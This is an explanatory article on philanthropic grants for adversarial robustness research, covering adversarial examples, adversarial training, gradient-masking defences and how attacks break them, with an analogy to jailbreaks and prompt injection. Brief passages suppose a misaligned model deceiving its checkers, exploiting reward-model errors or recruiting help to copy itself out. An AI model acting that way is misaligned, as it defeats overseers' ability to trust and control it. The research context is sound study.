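# Philanthropic funding of adversarial robustness research and what it contributed to AI alignment

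## What are adversarial examples, and how do they resemble jailbreaks?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning model keeps behaving correctly on inputs chosen by someone trying to make it fail. Computer scientists were already studying the problem in spam filters in the early 2000s. The field grew large after 2013, when researchers found that changes to a picture that no person could see could cause image classifiers to make gross mistakes. Much of the field has since moved on to chatbots. Around 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for robustness research at university groups, with the largest grant going to Aleksander Mądry at MIT. Its stated purpose was AI safety, particularly alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its designers intend, even when it is very capable. In its *Request for proposals for projects in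 AI alignment*, Open Philanthropy asked for work towards systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended".

### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, often by a change too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and ran an optimiser to find the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. This worked on every picture and every network they tried. AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after they had been altered, though each looked the same as its original.

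Random noise does much less damage than changes tailored to fool a classifier. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left a classifier right 51% of the time, while tailored changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The tailored changes also worked, to a degree, on networks they were not built against, which researchers call transfer. Changes built against one small network made another of a different size misread 20% of its digits, while stronger random noise caused that second network no errors.

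Small changes to an image can fool a classifier in large part because their effects add up across many pixels. For example, a classifier might multiply each of 1,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and add up the results, answering "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If a picture of a cat scores 2, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.03 can lower every pixel with a positive weight and raise every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.003, but all 1,000 together lower it by 3, to −1, and the answer becomes "dog". In general, the largest possible shift is ε, the permitted change per pixel, times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.03 × 100 = 3. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and the score would typically move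 by about 0.1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument in general form. The shift in the model's output grows with the number of inputs while the change to any single input stays tiny, so a model with enough inputs is vulnerable. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which an attack of this kind raised to 99%. They also claimed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near any given picture. The attack they derived from this, the fast gradient sign method, needs only the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient gives the direction in which to move each pixel to make the answer worse. The attacker moves every pixel once, by ε, in that direction.

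The attack works, but the explanation for it is less secure for deep networks than for the toy case. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and reported that a picture and its attacked version usually do not lie in the same linear piece of the network, and that the attack direction crosses more bends than a random direction does. Theorists are still working on a fuller account, including in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

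### What the attacker may do

An attacker without limits can always change a model's answer, for example by replacing a photo of a cat with one of a dog. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, the claim is either impossible to falsify or trivial to falsify. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A "white-box" attacker has the model's full weights, while a "black-box" attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

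In image work, the limit on changes is usually a perturbation budget, again written ε, which is the largest change allowed to each input value. A common choice is 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.03 on the scale of the toy example. The reasoning is that a change so small cannot alter what the picture shows, so a changed answer must be a mistake. This reasoning soon fails for larger budgets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change each value by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture plain grey.

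Real attackers seldom face such a rule. Someone disguising malware needs it to still run but has no reason to keep it close to a harmless program. Carlini and colleagues concede this and defend the budget as a minimum test. A model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, while passing is much weaker evidence that the model will withstand them.

The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. The test suite in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), for example, runs four attacks on each picture and counts the picture as misclassified if any of them succeeds. A better attack can only lower the figure, so every published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

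Evaluating a defence depends heavily on the quality of the attack. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and Carlini's group treats it as the most important part of an evaluation. For example, a defence may scramble the gradients that standard attacks rely on. Those attacks then fail and the defence looks strong, although the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can find them by using a different loss or estimating the gradient from the model's outputs. Attacks like these have broken many published defences.

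### Training against the attack

The most successful practical defence has been adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks generated against it during the training. Goodfellow's team had tried this with their one-step attack, and error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it above 86%. Mądry's group turned the idea into a single optimisation problem:

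$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f the network, θ its weights and L the loss. The change to the picture is δ, and the condition under "max" keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The attacker solves the inner part by finding the permitted change that makes the answer as wrong as possible. The defender solves the outer part by choosing the weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible. A network with a loss near zero on this problem has almost no adversarial examples within the limit set by ε.

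Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between the two sides. Mądry and colleagues ran the loop as follows on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

1. Take a batch of pictures and start each one at a random point within 8 brightness levels of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
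3. If a pixel has strayed more than 8 levels from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the "projection" in projected gradient ascent.
4. Do this seven times in all.
5. Hold the altered pictures fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Go on to the next batch and build new attacks, because the weights have changed and the old attacks are out of date.

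Each update of the weights costs eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one.

Step 5 may not be valid, because it ignores the fact that the worst δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst-case input still gives a valid direction of descent for the whole problem. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, since they have kinks and seven steps find only an approximate worst case, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The attacker's search could also stop at a mediocre solution when another δ in the box would produce a much higher loss. To check, Mądry's group restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.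 Their evidence covers only the attacks they could run, so it doesn't prove the conjecture.

The results of adversarial training depended on the attack used and the size of the network. Networks trained against the one-step attack with a large budget learned to resist that attack but remained highly vulnerable to the seven-step one. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every picture to the same class.

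A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. The toy classifier already has such a proof for an input that scores 2, since no attack that moves each pixel by less than 0.02 can flip its answer.

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a certified one by adding random noise to many copies of the input and returning the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The larger the winning answer's share, the larger the change to the input that provably cannot alter the result. The proof holds with very high probability, not certainty, because one can only estimate that share by sampling.

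### From pictures to chatbots

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, treat jailbreaks as adversarial examples because in both cases someone looks for the input that makes a trained network behave worst. Some researchers moved from one problem to the other. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), begins with perturbed images and ends with attacks and defences for chatbots. But jailbreaks lack nearly all the features that made the image problem tractable.

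| | Image attack | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker search? | Small changes to the pixels of a given picture | Any text, from role-play to gibberish, in one message or many |
| What counts as success? | The model gives a wrong label | The model gives harmful help |
| Must the change be small? | Yes, within ε | No |
| Is "wrong" well defined? | Yes, the picture has a known label | No, someone has to judge the reply |

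Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the budget doesn't apply to jailbreaks. An image's correct label depends on what it shows, so the attacker has to keep the picture recognisably the same. A ban on bomb-making instructions holds whatever the user types, and there is no original input to stay close to. A user attacking a chatbot directly also doesn't need to hide anything. Stealth can matter when the attacker is a third party, such as someone who plants instructions in an email that a user's AI assistant will process. This is called prompt injection.

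Jailbreaks are also harder to search for. Text is made of words or pieces of words, which cannot be changed by a small amount such as 0.03, so gradients are a poor guide unless the chatbot also accepts pictures. Attackers usually aim at a stand-in for harm, such as getting the reply to begin with an agreeable phrase. Someone must then decide whether the reply is harmful. Researchers commonly use another language model for this, and Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. People without expert knowledge also struggle, since they cannot tell whether, for example, instructions for building a bomb would work. Some cases technically meet the definition of a jailbreak but reveal nothing, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has just supplied.

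### Whose attack?

Jailbreaks are a problem of misuse, which AI safety researchers usually keep separate from misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, distinguishes the two by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse, who instructs the model to do harm that the developer does not want, and the model itself in misalignment, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For instance, a misaligned model might give answers that satisfy its human checkers although it has the knowledge to recognise them as wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely, to include biases that the model picked up in training. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together, as when a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

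Progress on alignment need not be progress on robustness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, and that robustness is among the things needed to reduce that risk. Open Philanthropy has separated the two less sharply. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical safety research, lists "Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment" as a single area.

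The claim that robustness research helps alignment can mean at least three things. The plainest is that it helps models resist malicious users. Here the threat is misuse by people, and the methods carry over most directly. Shah and colleagues want testers who look for new jailbreaks to have full knowledge of the safeguards, as in an adaptive attack. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for alignment itself. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if a very capable model is safe only because it is aligned, an input that makes it misaligned even once would be devastating. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues instead that an aligned system that outsiders can exploit is not necessarily dangerous, particularly if the system can repair itself.

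FAR.AI worried about models that train or check other models. Developers commonly train a chatbot to score well with a second network, a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict which replies people will prefer. The chatbot can then learn to exploit the reward model's errors. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) compares exploiting such errors to adversarial examples. In the formula above, the chatbot's training takes the attacker's role and the reward model is the target, even if nobody intends any harm. FAR.AI subjectively rated the risk as high wherever one model supplies another's training signal, and as low to medium for tools that only inspect a model, since training does not directly reward the model for fooling them.

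Robustness can also mean that the model itself never takes a rare catastrophic action, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Ordinary testing is nearly useless for finding such rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2019 that a system that fails once in a billion cases has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests, whereas someone hunting for the failure may find it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried hunting for failures in a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. They trained a filter to block any continuation of a story in which a character gets hurt, paid people to write passages that slipped past it, and trained the filter again on what those people found. They set no limit ε on how much an input could change, and human readers had to decide what counted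 as an injury, so in form their problem is closer to a jailbreak than to an image attack. This method also needs overseers who can recognise a catastrophic output when training turns one up, which was a safe assumption for injuries in short stories.

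## Which robustness groups were funded, when, and on what stated grounds?

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety work in 2015, when the field was young, and concentrated on building institutions and training experts, according to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Its grants for 2020 totaled more than $200 million across many causes, including AI, malaria research and criminal justice reform, according to co-founder Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. Formally, Open Philanthropy only recommended grants, and the money usually came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

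Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of AI, distinguished strategic risks from misalignment risks in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). Strategic risks come from how influential actors react to advanced AI, while misalignment risks arise if AI systems don't reliably do what people want. Robustness research bears on misalignment in this broad sense, because a classifier that labels a slightly altered image of a school bus as an ostrich isn't reliably doing what people want.

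### Who received the money

Open Philanthropy made 17 grants for this research, totaling just under $6.8 million, to 15 researchers at ten universities. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed date or term.

| Researcher | University | Amount | Award date | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | February 2021 | 3 years |
| Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | – | 3 years |
| Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | – | 3 years |
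| Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | – | – |
| Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | After August 2021 | 3 years |
| Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | – | 3 years |
| Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | – | – |
| Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 2021 or earlier | 3 years |
| Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 2021 or earlier | 3 years |
| Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | – | 3 years |
| Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 | 3 years |
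| Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | 2021 or earlier | 3 years |
| Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January 2021 | 3 years |
| Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | By March 2024 | 3 years |
| Zhang | Purdue | $170,000 | – | – |
| Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | After January 2021 | – |
| Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | August 2021 | – |
| **Total** | | **$6,776,648** | | |

Mądry's grant from Open Philanthropy makes up about a fifth of the total. It is almost twice the next largest, which Good Ventures lists as $730,000 over three years for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. The University of Tübingen in Germany received slightly more in total than MIT, with $1,465,000 for three researchers.

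Many of the other grants are nearly the same size. Open Philanthropy gave David Wagner at Berkeley $330,000 over three years. Dawn Song and Zico Kolter received the same amount, and Dimitris Tsipras received $792 more. These amounts look like a standard package rather than budgets worked out for each project. Open Philanthropy later gave Cihang Xie's laboratory $114,000 towards the salaries and other costs of two graduate students, so the typical grant would have paid for a few people, and Mądry's for a sizeable part of a research group.

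Several recipients had already co-written central papers in the field. Schmidt and Tsipras were two of Mądry's four co-authors on the 2017 adversarial training paper, and the three of them together received $2.49 million, more than a third of the total. Kolter had helped prove the guarantee for randomised smoothing. Matthias Hein had co-written the test suite that runs four attacks on each picture, and Mądry, Tsipras and Wieland Brendel had worked with Carlini on the 2019 guide to evaluating defences.

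Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures described five of the grants, worth $2.24 million in total, as support for "early-career" research by Schmidt, Brendel, Tsipras, Xie and Robin Jia. Open Philanthropy first funded Aditi Raghunathan when she was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, and later gave her about four times as much when she was a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

The amount awarded can also differ from the amount spent. After Chaowei Xiao moved from Arizona State to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Open Philanthropy reported in March 2024 that the remaining $180,707 of his $200,000 grant had moved with him. Xiao had spent less than a tenth of the grant on research at Arizona State.

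The total leaves out some related security work. The largest grant left out is the $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning for research led by Gary McGraw. His group planned to classify the known attacks on machine learning systems and analyse the risks built into their design, which is a much broader subject than whether a model withstands altered inputs.

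### When the grants were made

Almost all of the grant money for robustness research came after the field's boom in the late 2010s. Listings of the foundation's grants date Mądry's award to February 2021. Xie's first grant dates from January 2021, and Raghunathan's postdoctoral support from August 2021. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* also gives August 2021 for Jia's grant.

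Karnofsky, however, listed "a number of grants" for adversarial robustness among the foundation's highlights of 2020, without naming the recipients. Most likely, staff decided on the first grants during 2020 and the official award dates followed a few months later.

The careers of the two main investigators suggest the same period. For many of its grants, Open Philanthropy names a "grant investigator", the staff member who looked into the case. Dewey and Catherine Olsson shared this role for the grants to Mądry, Wagner, Song and Hein, which total $2.39 million. Olsson was still an engineer at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, in November 2018. Dewey was receiving grants himself by May 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* describes a further $175,000 for his own work on alignment and calls him the foundation's former programme officer. Dewey and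 Olsson must therefore have investigated these four grants after late 2018 and very probably before mid-2021.

Open Philanthropy's grants funded these groups' later work and came too late to have contributed to the work that made them known. By February 2021, Mądry's paper on adversarial training was more than three years old and Kolter's on randomised smoothing was about two. MIT also had a public award for research on the subject from August 2018 to July 2021, according to CPS-VO's *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a project page on a site for researchers in computer security and related fields.

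Open Philanthropy's largest call for academic alignment research in these years focused on other topics. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists the results of this open call, which came to $14,459,002 in April 2022, more than twice the sum of all 17 robustness grants. Most of the recipients were academics. The headings included forecasting risks, improving human feedback, and making AI truthful and honest, but not adversarial robustness. The foundation continued to fund robustness, with second grants to Raghunathan and Xie, but the big round of robustness funding seems to have lasted only a year or two.

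### What the foundation had paid for earlier

Before 2020, Open Philanthropy spent very little specifically on robustness research. In April 2018, according to the grant listings, it gave Stanford $6,771 for a workshop on machine learning and computer security at NIPS, as machine learning's main annual conference was then usually called. In July 2018 it gave Stanford $100,000 for research on machine learning security by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Machine Learning Security Research* calls this an unrestricted gift, so Boneh's group did not have to spend it on a particular project.

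The smallest payment was $2,351 from Open Philanthropy, which reimbursed Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai for the technology costs of a study on "unforeseen adversaries". These are attackers whose methods the defender did not anticipate. For instance, a network trained to resist small changes to each pixel may have no defence against someone who distorts the picture in another way. The foundation expected the study to speed up progress on "adversarial, worst-case robustness". It doesn't usually publish contracts this small, but made an exception.

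Open Philanthropy also supported doctoral students through fellowships. The Open Phil AI Fellowship admitted its third class in 2020, and robustness was among the topics it suggested to applicants. For the class of 2022, Open Philanthropy chose Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robustness. Gleave had shown that an AI can be made to fail by an opponent using an "adversarial policy", a way of playing that confuses the AI without necessarily playing well. These fellowships paid for students' training and largely let them choose their own research problems.

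### The reasons the foundation gave

For at least 12 of the 17 grants, the only reason Open Philanthropy published was that it supported the research "as a means to improve AI safety". These include grants of $575,000 to Matthias Bethge and $87,829 to Raghunathan. In these cases, Open Philanthropy did not explain how robustness would improve safety, or whether the danger it had in mind was a malicious user or a misaligned model.

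Small differences in wording between the grant descriptions give some idea of the grants' scope. Open Philanthropy funded Brendel for work on "robustness", without the word "adversarial". Jia's grant also covered "out-of-distribution generalization", which means handling inputs unlike the training data, whether or not anyone chose them to cause errors. The descriptions of Xiao's grant and the second grants to Xie and Raghunathan omit the phrase about improving safety, but the foundation still filed all three under potential risks from advanced AI.

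The announcements may be brief partly because of how the foundation prepared them. For Kolter's grant, Open Philanthropy noted that Olsson had reviewed the text but not written it, and that staff at Carnegie Mellon had reviewed it too. Several of the other announcements include the same note. Open Philanthropy was unlikely to assess a recipient frankly in a text that the recipient's university would check before publication.

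Open Philanthropy gave a longer explanation for its much smaller gift to Boneh and Tramèr, which Dewey investigated. It wrote that research on machine learning security "probes worst-case performance of learned models", and that this was a promising way to make sure that models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them will do well on an ordinary test, because most photos of cows have grass in them. Someone looking for the worst case will eventually try a photo of a cow on a beach, and the classifier's mistake will show that it never learned what a cow is.

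The foundation gave three reasons for the gift. It considered Tramèr a very strong student who was already doing excellent work. It expected excellent work on machine learning security to be very important for AI safety. It also thought that more funding in areas relevant to safety would generally move the field in a direction it liked, and it called the gift "a small nudge" that way.

The first two reasons hold only if the research turns out well and proves useful for safety. The third concerns influence, and could hold even if Tramèr's own research produced nothing useful, as long as other researchers noticed what a funder worried about advanced AI was willing to pay for. The foundation claimed only modest influence for the $100,000 grant. It published no comparable reasoning when it announced Mądry's grant, which was 14 times as large.

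The fellowship programme supplies the most detailed account of how robustness was supposed to matter for alignment. Open Philanthropy sorted many of its suggested topics into three categories:

- **Reward learning** is about giving a system the right goal. Many goals are too complicated to write down, and a crude substitute could be dangerous. A system told to maximise the money in a bank account might commit crimes to do it.
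- **Reliability** is about getting a system to behave as desired on inputs that lie outside its training data or that someone has generated to manipulate it. On such inputs it may perform "arbitrarily poorly".
- **Interpretability** is about inspecting the inside of a model to understand how it works and how it might fail.

Adversarial robustness falls under reliability. The foundation added that reliability failures could be especially harmful if they caused a system to learn its objective incorrectly. This ties robustness closely to alignment, because a system that learns its goal from human feedback and misreads some unusual cases may go on to pursue the wrong goal competently.

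The foundation drew up the categories by imagining that very powerful AI would come from the same general methods as the AI of the time, then asking how those methods might fail to produce aligned systems. On this approach, it is reasonable to work on a known flaw in today's classifiers, because similar networks may one day run something far more consequential. The list of topics came from advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford and from other researchers, and the foundation warned applicants not to treat it as complete.

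This account may not reflect the foundation's reasons for the university grants. The foundation wrote it for doctoral students choosing a topic, not to justify paying professors. This version also mentions Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, so it may be later than some of the grants. The general idea is older, though, since the reasons for the 2018 gift were similar.

### What Olsson thought the research was for

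Olsson investigated at least eight of the 17 grants, worth $3.9 million. She worked with Dewey on four of them and with Nick Beckstead, another member of the foundation's staff, on Brendel's grant and the first one to Xie, as Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* notes. Open Philanthropy named only Olsson for the Tsipras and Kolter grants. Her views are therefore the best available guide to the thinking behind the programme, although she set them out before she was judging grants.

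In November 2018 Olsson worked at Google Brain on the team of Ian Goodfellow, who had devised the fast gradient sign method. In *PhD or programming?*, an episode of a podcast about careers that do good, Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked her why the work mattered, and she argued roughly as follows.

1. Many routes to powerful AI involve machine learning, in which nobody designs each part of the system by hand.
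2. Such a system learns whatever it learns from its data, and this is not exactly what its makers wished.
3. Adversarial examples are evidence of this, since they show that classifiers have not learned the concepts people hoped they would learn.
4. If powerful systems resemble today's, researchers will have to solve this problem first.

Olsson thought it very unlikely that anyone would disrupt a real system by slightly altering every pixel. She called the problem "a real valuable toy problem" on which researchers could refine their definitions and concepts.

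This argument is more careful than the phrase in the grant announcements, and it is open to a more specific objection. Adversarial examples do show that a model has learned something other than what people intended, but removing them doesn't necessarily make the model learn the right thing. A network trained against changes of up to 8 brightness levels may have learned only to ignore changes of that size, and could still be identifying cows by the grass. A toy problem is useful to the extent that the methods and concepts developed on it still work without the simplifications.

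Daniel Ziegler, who later led the Redwood Research experiment on injuries in stories, was then an engineer on OpenAI's safety team. On the same podcast, he divided the task of making a powerful system safe into giving it the right objective and getting it to pursue that objective robustly. He placed adversarial examples in the second part, along with safe behaviour during training. He said his own team cared about robustness but had so far concentrated more on the objective.

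Olsson returned to the subject in March 2019 in *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a short post on a forum for alignment researchers. She argued that people outside the field often confuse studying adversarial examples as an unsolved scientific problem with studying them because attackers might use them. Experts in machine learning usually know the difference, she wrote, but journalists and people in policy often miss it. She saw a similar confusion around agent foundations, theoretical research on how an ideal reasoner would think and act, whose researchers also struggled to explain why their work was important. She left open which lines of work on adversarial examples would yield lasting insights and which were dead ends.

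One reader of the post doubted that robustness researchers shared Olsson's view, since many papers proposed new kinds of adversarial example without giving a motive related to an unsolved problem. That reader allowed that researchers might privately agree with Olsson but write their papers differently to get them accepted. In another reply, a reader asked how small changes to images were connected to the danger of optimising an imperfect measure of what people want, "beyond general handwaving about the deficiencies of machine learning". The case for the grants depends on such a connection if the foundation is concerned with misaligned AI rather than only with hackers.

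### Motives the foundation did not state

The foundation may also have wanted to draw respected academics and their students towards AI safety. It never gave this as a reason for the 17 grants, but some evidence supports it. Its early AI programme concentrated on developing talent, and one stated purpose of its fellowships was to foster a community of researchers. It spoke of a "nudge" in 2018, which shows that it was thinking about its effect on the field as well as about particular results. The money also went to several of the best-known people in robustness.

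One would also expect these choices from a funder that simply wanted good robustness research. Such a funder would approach the people who had already done the best work and add some promising younger ones. The "early-career" grants fit either motive, since a young professor with a new laboratory may be easier to persuade to work on new problems, but may also need money more.

Open Philanthropy also did not explain in its announcements why it gave Mądry more than four times as much as Wagner, Song or Kolter, or what it hoped any of them would achieve in three years.

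## How much progress had robustness research made on images?

By early 2021, the best networks still correctly classified about two-thirds of the images in the field's standard test when attacked, while an undefended network classified none correctly. These figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that Hein co-wrote. Its main table covers the CIFAR-10 dataset and lets attacks change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255.

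| Network | Date | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry's group | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best before the grants | October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Top of the leaderboard in April 2026 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

About three-quarters of the improvement on Mądry's network came before the grants. The leaderboard omits at least one higher result. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% ordinary accuracy.

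The leading networks still use adversarial training, and much of the gain came from training on more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but the network at the top of the table also trained on 300 million synthetic ones. When Wu and colleagues trained a network on the original images alone, it reached 57% accuracy under a somewhat weaker attack. The same network reached 74% when nine-tenths of its training images were synthetic.

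Certified defences were much further behind. One network on the leaderboard is proven robust on 32.24% of the test pictures and classifies 32.64% correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 categories of photograph, researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel by only 4 brightness levels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust networks with undefended ones, reports 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% ordinary accuracy for the leaderboard's best entry. Wang, Li and colleagues had already reached 71.0% and 83.9% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). They trained a network of about a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images, and reduced the computation needed by using small images and weak attacks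 for most of the training. The work came from Cihang Xie's group, and an Open Philanthropy gift partly supported it.

### How far could more computing power go?

Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains from scale were running out. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, were less hopeful about CIFAR-10, although they had trained the network at the top of its leaderboard. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, then fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality it has the form

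$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters constants that they estimated. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but nothing shrinks E. The fitted value of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The team estimated that people also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures. A network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match them, which would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. The exact figure isn't very reliable, because it is hundreds of millions of times more than the team's best network used. But it suggests that larger training runs alone won't close the gap, and the team called for better algorithms and network designs.

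The human figure comes from three members of the research team. They looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the team's best network and got about 64% right. The team assumed people would also be right about every picture the network had classified correctly, which gives 90% overall.

The raters' mistakes revealed a flaw in the test. The team used their answers and GPT-4's to judge that 727 of the attacked pictures no longer clearly showed what their labels said, and that some now clearly showed something else. Attacks on a robust network can therefore change what CIFAR-10's tiny pictures show, even within the budget. Excluding those 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79% and the human estimate to 96%.

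### Defences that only looked strong

Most proposed defences did far worse than their inventors reported. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine supposedly resisted attackers with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on scrambled gradients, a flaw known as gradient masking. The team broke six of these seven completely and one partially, and reduced four to 0% robust accuracy.

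The toy cat-or-dog classifier from earlier shows how masking works. Suppose a defender tries to remove small changes by rounding each of the 1,000 pixel values to the nearest 0.01 before the classifier weights and adds them.

1. The attacker computes how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Rounding absorbs a tiny change, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
2. An attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. It leaves the picture alone, and the defence looks perfect.
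3. The adversarial example still exists. If every pixel moves by 0.03 in the harmful direction, every rounded value also moves by 0.03, and a score of 2 falls to −1 as it did before.
4. To find this example, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient. The gradient is then simply the list of weights, and their signs give the right direction for every pixel.

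Athalye and colleagues used this trick on defences that process a picture but leave it nearly unchanged. For defences that alter the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences ran the picture through a long chain of computations, which made the gradient vanish or explode. For these, they rewrote the problem in terms of variables with usable gradients.

They also listed signs that an attack has failed because of masking rather than because the network is robust:

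- A one-step attack beats an attack of many steps, which suggests that the longer search got stuck.
- An attacker who sees only the outputs beats one who has the weights, although the second could do everything the first does.
- An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some pictures, although it should always succeed.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
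- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

Mądry's group had run all of these checks on adversarial training, which kept 47% robust accuracy in the 2018 study. Its robust accuracy on the leaderboard is now 44%, so several years of better attacks have lowered the figure only slightly.

Carlini and others turned these lessons into the 2019 guide to evaluating defences. A year later, to check whether the field had improved, he, Tramèr, Brendel and Mądry spent two months attacking thirteen newer defences and broke all of them (Carlini 2020, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*). The researchers who proposed ten of these defences had tried an adaptive attack, which Carlini considered a big improvement. But their attacks were too weak, often because of gradient masking, and some of them had argued at length that their defence did not depend on gradient masking.

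The team had picked defences that looked interesting, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. Carlini said the problem persisted because testing a defence properly is hard, too few reviewers know how to do it, and a researcher who breaks their own defence has nothing to publish.

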